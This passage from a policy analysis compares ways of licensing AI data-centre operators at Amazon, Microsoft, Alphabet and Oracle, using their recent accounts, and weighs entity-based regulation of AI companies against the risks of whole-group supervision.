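The subsidiary-only design does worst on the group's own training runs. The licence could forbid the arm to start a large job without a written purpose, and the regulator could order the arm to stop any job the regulator knew about. But if the group's AI laboratory described a training run as a test of new chips, inspectors could not check the laboratory's project plan. With parent duties, the parent would sign the description and be responsible if it was false, and inspectors could compare it with the laboratory's records. Under a whole-group design, inspectors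 could ask about any project without needing a specific clause to permit it. They would still have to pick the right project out of thousands, and AIG's supervisor missed the swaps business despite having authority over the parent.

The whole-group design has its clearest advantage in preventing theft through shared systems. A subsidiary-only licence could let inspectors examine the parent's login service because the arm uses it. They might well find the fault, but the arm could not repair it. A licence that put duties on the parent would let the regulator order the parent to make the repair, provided the licence covered the faulty system. Drafters might well list the login service and the software-update system but overlook an acquired company's laptop, which was one of the weak points in the 2023 Microsoft intrusion. A clause covering any system through which somebody could gain control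 of licensed machines would close most of this gap, though the parent's lawyers would dispute which systems it covered.

A prepaid shutdown fund can work under any of the designs, but it does not help if the parent halves the security budget while the site is open. Fining the arm or freezing its growth would bring in no money, but the parent could be sued if it had signed a contract to pay for guards and engineers. If the parent went bankrupt, that contract might be worth little, and only the fund would be safe.

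Whole-group supervision would give the earliest warning, since inspectors could read the parent's cash forecast. But authority to supervise a parent does not oblige the parent to pay. The Federal Reserve supervised Hawkeye Bancorp and could not make it rescue its bank.

### Four sets of accounts

The companies differ so much that the same design would work differently in each. The figures below are for July to September 2026, except Oracle's, which are for June to August. Free cash flow is the cash from running the business minus spending on property and equipment.

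| | Amazon | Microsoft | Alphabet | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $201.9 billion | $92.3 billion | $127.6 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Cloud revenue | $46.0 billion (AWS) | $33.2 billion (Azure) | $30.7 billion (Google Cloud) | $11.6 billion, including $7.4 billion from infrastructure |
| Cloud share of revenue | 23% | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| Cloud share of operating profit | 63% | Azure's profit not published | 27% | Cloud profit not published |
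| Capital spending | About $220 billion planned for 2026 | $45.2 billion, with about $175 billion planned for 2026 | $51.4 billion, with $195–205 billion planned for 2026 | About $28 billion |
| Free cash flow | –$42.4 billion over 12 months | $18.6 billion | –$9.1 billion | About –$5 billion |
| Debt and leases | Net debt of $157.7 billion, including leases | $329.1 billion of leases not yet begun in June | Net cash of $123.2 billion, after leases | $248 billion of leases not yet begun in November 2025 |

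The cloud figures are not strictly comparable, because Google Cloud's and Oracle's include office or business software, while Azure's excludes Microsoft 365.

### Amazon

Amazon's cloud business is the easiest to license, because Amazon Web Services, Inc. and Amazon Data Services, Inc. already exist. Financial Express' *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion* (2026) reports that AWS made $17.8 billion of the group's operating income in the third quarter, on less than a quarter of its sales. A sanction against AWS alone would therefore get the attention of the parent company's executives. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, from current sales of $184 billion a year. If a capacity freeze stopped that growth for a year, AWS's annual sales rate would end the year about $74 billion below plan. This is the best argument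 for the subsidiary-only design, and it is stronger for Amazon than for Alphabet.

AWS probably depends on the rest of Amazon and the group's lenders to fund part of its planned expansion, however. At the latest quarter's rate, its operating income is about $71 billion a year, roughly a third of Amazon's planned capital spending of $220 billion. That comparison overstates the shortfall, because depreciation reduces profit without using cash, and the $220 billion also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites, as Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* reported. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)* notes that Amazon is relying more on debt markets. A ring-fence for AWS should therefore limit transfers from AWS to its affiliates but let the parent put money in.

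Amazon also has a stake in one of its cloud customers, the AI developer Anthropic. Amazon's profits in the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on that stake, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). An AWS manager deciding whether to report Anthropic or cut off its access to AWS machines would know that the parent stood to lose money. This conflict makes the "strong" verdict on customers less secure, even though Anthropic is a separate company with its own managers. The licence could require AWS to tell the regulator directly about any suspected breach by a customer in which the parent had a large investment, before anyone at the parent reviewed the case.

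### Microsoft

Microsoft's accounts include at least three measures of the size of its cloud business. Azure brought in 36% of revenue in the quarter. "Microsoft Cloud", which adds Microsoft 365 and other online software, brought in $63.9 billion, or 69%. According to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, a new segment called Agents and Infra brought in $76.8 billion, or 83%. ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %* describes the segment as a combination of cloud services, business software and AI. Microsoft reported three segments as recently as June and now reports two, so a licence that defined the data-centre arm by segment would already be out of date.

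Microsoft has published Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars for the first time, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Previously it gave only growth rates. It still does not publish Azure's profit, so a regulator could not tell from the accounts whether Azure earned enough to pay for its own security.

If Microsoft Corporation itself runs Azure, a subsidiary-only design needs a new company to hold the licence, and Microsoft's leases would make that hard. BTW Media reported that Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $329.1 billion a year later, or about two and a half years of Azure's revenue at the current rate. Landlords who had agreed to rent to one of the world's strongest borrowers would probably want the parent's guarantee before accepting a new subsidiary as tenant, so the subsidiary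 would depend on its parent from the first day.

The alternative is to license Microsoft Corporation but limit the conditions to its data-centre work. American universities that run research reactors already hold licences of this kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can hold the whole university responsible, but it has no reason to inspect departments unconnected with the reactor. A similar licence for Microsoft would put the security failings of 2023 within the regulator's reach without its having to identify the right subsidiary. The disadvantage is that the regulator would have no separate data-centre company with its own directors and budget to protect, or one that a temporary manager could take over.

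Microsoft is also building too fast for a slow approval process. It told investors that it added 88 data centres in the year to June 2026, about one every four days. If two inspectors spent two weeks on each, the new sites would occupy about eight inspectors all year. The real number would be lower because many of the sites are abroad and some may be small. Even so, the regulator would need to approve the group's standard design and then inspect a sample of sites.

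A data-centre arm at Microsoft is unlikely to be underfunded for now. The company had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the quarter and repaid debt, while Amazon and Alphabet spent more than they took in.

### Alphabet

Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its share of Alphabet's revenue rose from under 15% in 2025 to 24% in the latest quarter. Alphabet meanwhile spent a record $51.4 billion on property and equipment, according to Gerut's *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026).

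Alphabet's data centres serve both Google Cloud and Gemini, so a licence that covered only Google Cloud would miss the use that matters most. Suppose Alphabet assigned 40,000 chips for 60 days to a job labelled "search quality". Under the subsidiary-only design, inspectors could read the label but not question the engineers who wrote it. Duties on the parent would work better, but their wording would matter. If the parent had to declare only training runs by its AI laboratory, a run ordered by the Search department would not be covered, although Search now depends heavily on AI and may need models as powerful as the laboratory's. The duty should apply to any run above a certain size, whoever orders it.

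Alphabet also sells its own AI chips, called TPUs, and counts the sales in its cloud revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Amazon plans to sell its chips to outsiders from late 2027. A parent that certifies how many chips its group controls would also have to list the chips it has sold and name the buyers. Otherwise it could claim to have sold any chips the inspector could not find. Large buyers would need their own licences.

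Alphabet needs a financial rescue least. According to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Alphabet (Q3 Results)*, it had $123.2 billion more cash than debts and leases at the end of September. Some of that money came from investors. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter, and analysts expect its free cash flow to stay negative until the autumn of 2027. A regulator that relied on the parent's wealth would need to check it every year.

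### Oracle

Oracle is much smaller than the other three, and cloud services already make up most of its business. They brought in $11.6 billion of its $19.3 billion revenue in the quarter to August, and infrastructure revenue more than doubled, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Operating cash flow was $23 billion and free cash flow was about –$5 billion, which implies capital spending of about $28 billion. That is far more than Oracle's revenue for the quarter and about half its capital spending in the whole of the previous financial year.

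It could do so partly because customers had, according to Oracle, prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts by May. The company says its new contracts will not change its plans for raising money, and in October it pledged to raise at most another $20 billion for AI through its 2030 financial year. If it keeps that promise, it will depend less on lenders and more on a few customers. Oracle says that at the end of August its customers had committed to buy $664 billion of services, more than eight years of revenue at the current rate. OpenAI's contract was reportedly worth about $300 billion when the companies agreed it in 2025.

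Oracle's leases are long and its customers' payments are uncertain. In November 2025 it had more than $100 billion of borrowings and the $248 billion of leases that had not begun, most of which run for at least 15 years. If OpenAI could not pay for its capacity in 2029, Oracle would still owe the rent and the interest. Its other businesses, such as databases, could not cover the gap for long. Managers would look for savings, and the security team at a half-empty campus would be easy to cut.

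A parent's promise of support is least useful for Oracle, because the parent and its data-centre arm would get into trouble together. The prepaid fund would help more. At the illustrative rate of $360,000 a megawatt, Oracle would set aside $360 million for a one-gigawatt campus, about 1.3% of what it spent on property and equipment in the latest quarter. The landlord's advance consent to an orderly closure would be as important as the fund, since Oracle does not own sites such as Abilene.

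Oracle also has the strongest case for financial supervision of the parent. An inspector could ask which loans fall due next year and what happens if the largest customer pays late, but those questions do not require authority over the whole group. The parent's duties could include a yearly cash forecast and a minimum cash balance, and would not cover the database business.

### The case for regulating whole companies

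*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, makes the best-developed argument for regulating AI companies as companies. It argues that a law on the most advanced AI should apply to a company because of what the company is, instead of which model it has trained or how customers use it. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House as an AI adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

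Rules based on models are weak because their thresholds can go out of date. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which improves its answers by using more computing power when a customer asks a question. It also released a smaller model, o1-mini, that almost certainly fell below the threshold. Regulators could keep revising the threshold, but they would first have to settle what counts as training, such as whether to include failed runs or the computing power used to produce artificial training data.

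Rules based on uses have a different problem, which is that users cannot easily detect dangerous tendencies that a model acquired in training. These rules also spread paperwork across the economy. A Texas bill, for example, might have required a small business to assess the risks of advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

Some dangers come from the developer or from a combination of models, rather than from any one model. A developer might fail to guard a valuable training method, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish its safety committee. Two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous together if one can act independently and the other knows a lot about biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with financial companies, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A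 medicine, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so the law can reasonably approve medicines one at a time.

Their illustrative law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This covers work on general-purpose models with abilities comparable to human reasoning. They stress that the amount could change, and that lawmakers could count only spending on computing power. They leave open how strict the duties should be, from regular disclosure to supervision as heavy as that of nuclear plants.

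The proposal does not carry over to data-centre operators as it stands, because it is about companies that develop AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet would very probably pass the $1 billion test as developers. Oracle might not, although it runs some of the largest training sites in the world. (A literal reading might count Oracle's spending on machines for OpenAI, since the definition includes any activity intended to train an advanced model, but lawmakers would have to make that clear.)

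Replacing research spending with data-centre spending would not fix the test either. At the $20 billion assumed earlier for a 500-megawatt site, $1 billion buys about 25 megawatts, so the law would cover any company that opened one modest site a year. Alphabet spends $1 billion in two days. Accounting changes can also alter reported spending without changing what a company builds. Microsoft recently began to spread the cost of data centres over 25 years instead of 15, which moves many future leases out of reported capital spending, as CFO Dive reported. This lowered its 2026 forecast from about $190 billion to $175 billion, though it had not cut its plans. Megawatts and chips are harder to reclassify. The test's planned-spending criterion is worth copying, because it would cover a company before its new sites opened.

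Some of the reasoning also applies less well to data centres. A model can change in an afternoon, but a campus takes a year or more to build and stays where it is, so a threshold based on the size of the facilities will go out of date more slowly than one based on models, provided it takes account of faster chips. The point about dangers that come from the way a company works does carry over. A badly run login service or weak checks on new employees can threaten an operator just as they can a developer, and the parent is usually responsible for logins and hiring checks.

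Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to try to avoid the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. They answer that courts and regulators have tools to deal with this, including the banking tests of control, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are involved. But a way around the threshold can be obvious and still legal. Everybody could see that the 1956 Act left out companies with a single bank, yet Congress didn't include them until 1970. The law therefore has to count the whole group's spending from the start.

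They also concede that regulating only the largest developers would not be enough if smaller ones could build very dangerous models. Data-centre licensing has the same limit, because a model that needs little computing power can run on machines far below any threshold.

None of this justifies supervising Amazon's shops. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate all of a developer's AI work, including its security and management, which is narrower than consolidated supervision of a banking group. In practice, their proposal is closer to placing strong duties on the parent company and supervising the AI laboratory directly.

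### The case against whole-group supervision

The direct cost of inspectors is the easiest objection to answer. The 20-person team assumed earlier for Amazon would cost $6 million a year. Adding five people for each of seven unrelated businesses would raise that to $16.5 million, less than a hundredth of one per cent of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. Compliance would cost the company much more, but even $2.5 billion a year, the top of the range Wells Fargo's chief executive gave for the bank's spending on regulatory problems, would be about 1% of that plan.

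The shortage of competent people is a more serious problem than the money. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect AI expertise to remain scarce in government, and 35 people who understood pharmacies and satellites would not help the agency read the logs of a training run, though its head would still have to read their reports. The agency could leave the posts empty, but then it would have legal authority over businesses it did not understand.

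Those unrelated businesses are large. Amazon's advertising brought in $19.6 billion in the quarter, and the group also sells groceries and medicines, launches satellites and develops driverless taxis. Inspectors could look into these businesses only when they affected the data centres, as Federal Reserve examiners do with non-bank businesses. But that would reduce the design's advantage, because inspectors who look only where they expect a problem will miss unexpected ones. Some of these businesses are also relevant, since driverless taxis and warehouse robots depend on AI models, and training one of those models could take a lot of chips.

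The hardest objection to answer concerns political reach. An agency that supervised all of Alphabet would have power over a company that runs the main search engine and YouTube. If Alphabet was waiting for permission to open a data centre, an official who wanted a video taken down might only need to telephone instead of issuing an order. American banks have similarly accused examiners of using "reputational risk" to push them into dropping lawful but unpopular customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan list the danger that regulation could help an authoritarian government among the questions they leave open.

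The law could confine the agency to AI risks, require a written record of every contact with the company and let courts review the agency's decisions. These protections work well against formal orders but much less well against informal pressure, because companies that depend on an agency for approvals rarely sue it over a telephone call. Any licence, even one that covers only the data centres, gives officials some of this leverage. But a regulator with no authority over YouTube has less excuse to make requests about it, and the company could more easily show that such a request was improper.

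How much licensing favours large companies depends on the design of the threshold. Suppose compliance costs $100 million a year whatever a company's size. That is about 0.05% of AWS's revenue at its current rate, but 5% of the revenue of a cloud company earning $2 billion. A high threshold exempts small companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, though a company just below it would have a reason to stop growing. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by requiring simple reports at 250 megawatts and the full licence at 500.

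Whole-group supervision in particular might not favour the giants. The extra burden would fall on Amazon and Alphabet, because a specialist cloud company that only rents out chips has no shops or search engine to supervise. The specialist could gain customers as a result, which would be good for competition but could also move training runs to companies with smaller security teams.

### How far each design would reach into Amazon

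The following estimates are for an American licence on Amazon. The count of companies is rough because Amazon does not publish a full list of its subsidiaries.

| Design | Legal companies | Business lines | Kinds of existing regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary-only | 2 to 5 | 1: cloud | 2: bank regulators and the export agency BIS |
| Subsidiary-plus-parent-duties | 6 to 15 | 3: cloud, AI development and chip design | 3: also the SEC |
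| Whole-group | Probably hundreds | About 10 | At least 9 |

If the rules covered only subsidiaries, the count would include Amazon Web Services, Inc., Amazon Data Services, Inc. and perhaps a few companies that hold particular sites. Adding duties for the parent would bring in Amazon.com, Inc., the companies that employ its AI researchers, its chip designer Annapurna Labs and whichever companies run its shared login and security systems. The SEC would have an interest because a parent that reported a serious breach to the compute regulator might also have to tell its shareholders.

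Under the whole-group design, the business lines would also include online shops, grocery shops, advertising, video and other subscriptions, pharmacy, satellites and driverless taxis. The compute regulator would then oversee some of the same companies as the Federal Trade Commission, the Food and Drug Administration, state pharmacy boards, the Federal Communications Commission, the Federal Aviation Administration (Amazon delivers some parcels by drone) and the federal road-safety agency. The Federal Reserve handles a similar overlap by relying on other agencies' reports, but a compute regulator could not do this because none of Amazon's other regulators examines AI training.

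These counts measure legal authority, but inspectors would visit far fewer places. The middle design's coverage would also change depending on where the work was done. If Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, started a training run above the reporting threshold, the parent would have to declare it, and inspectors could question Zoox's engineers about that run but would have no reason to ask about its taxis.
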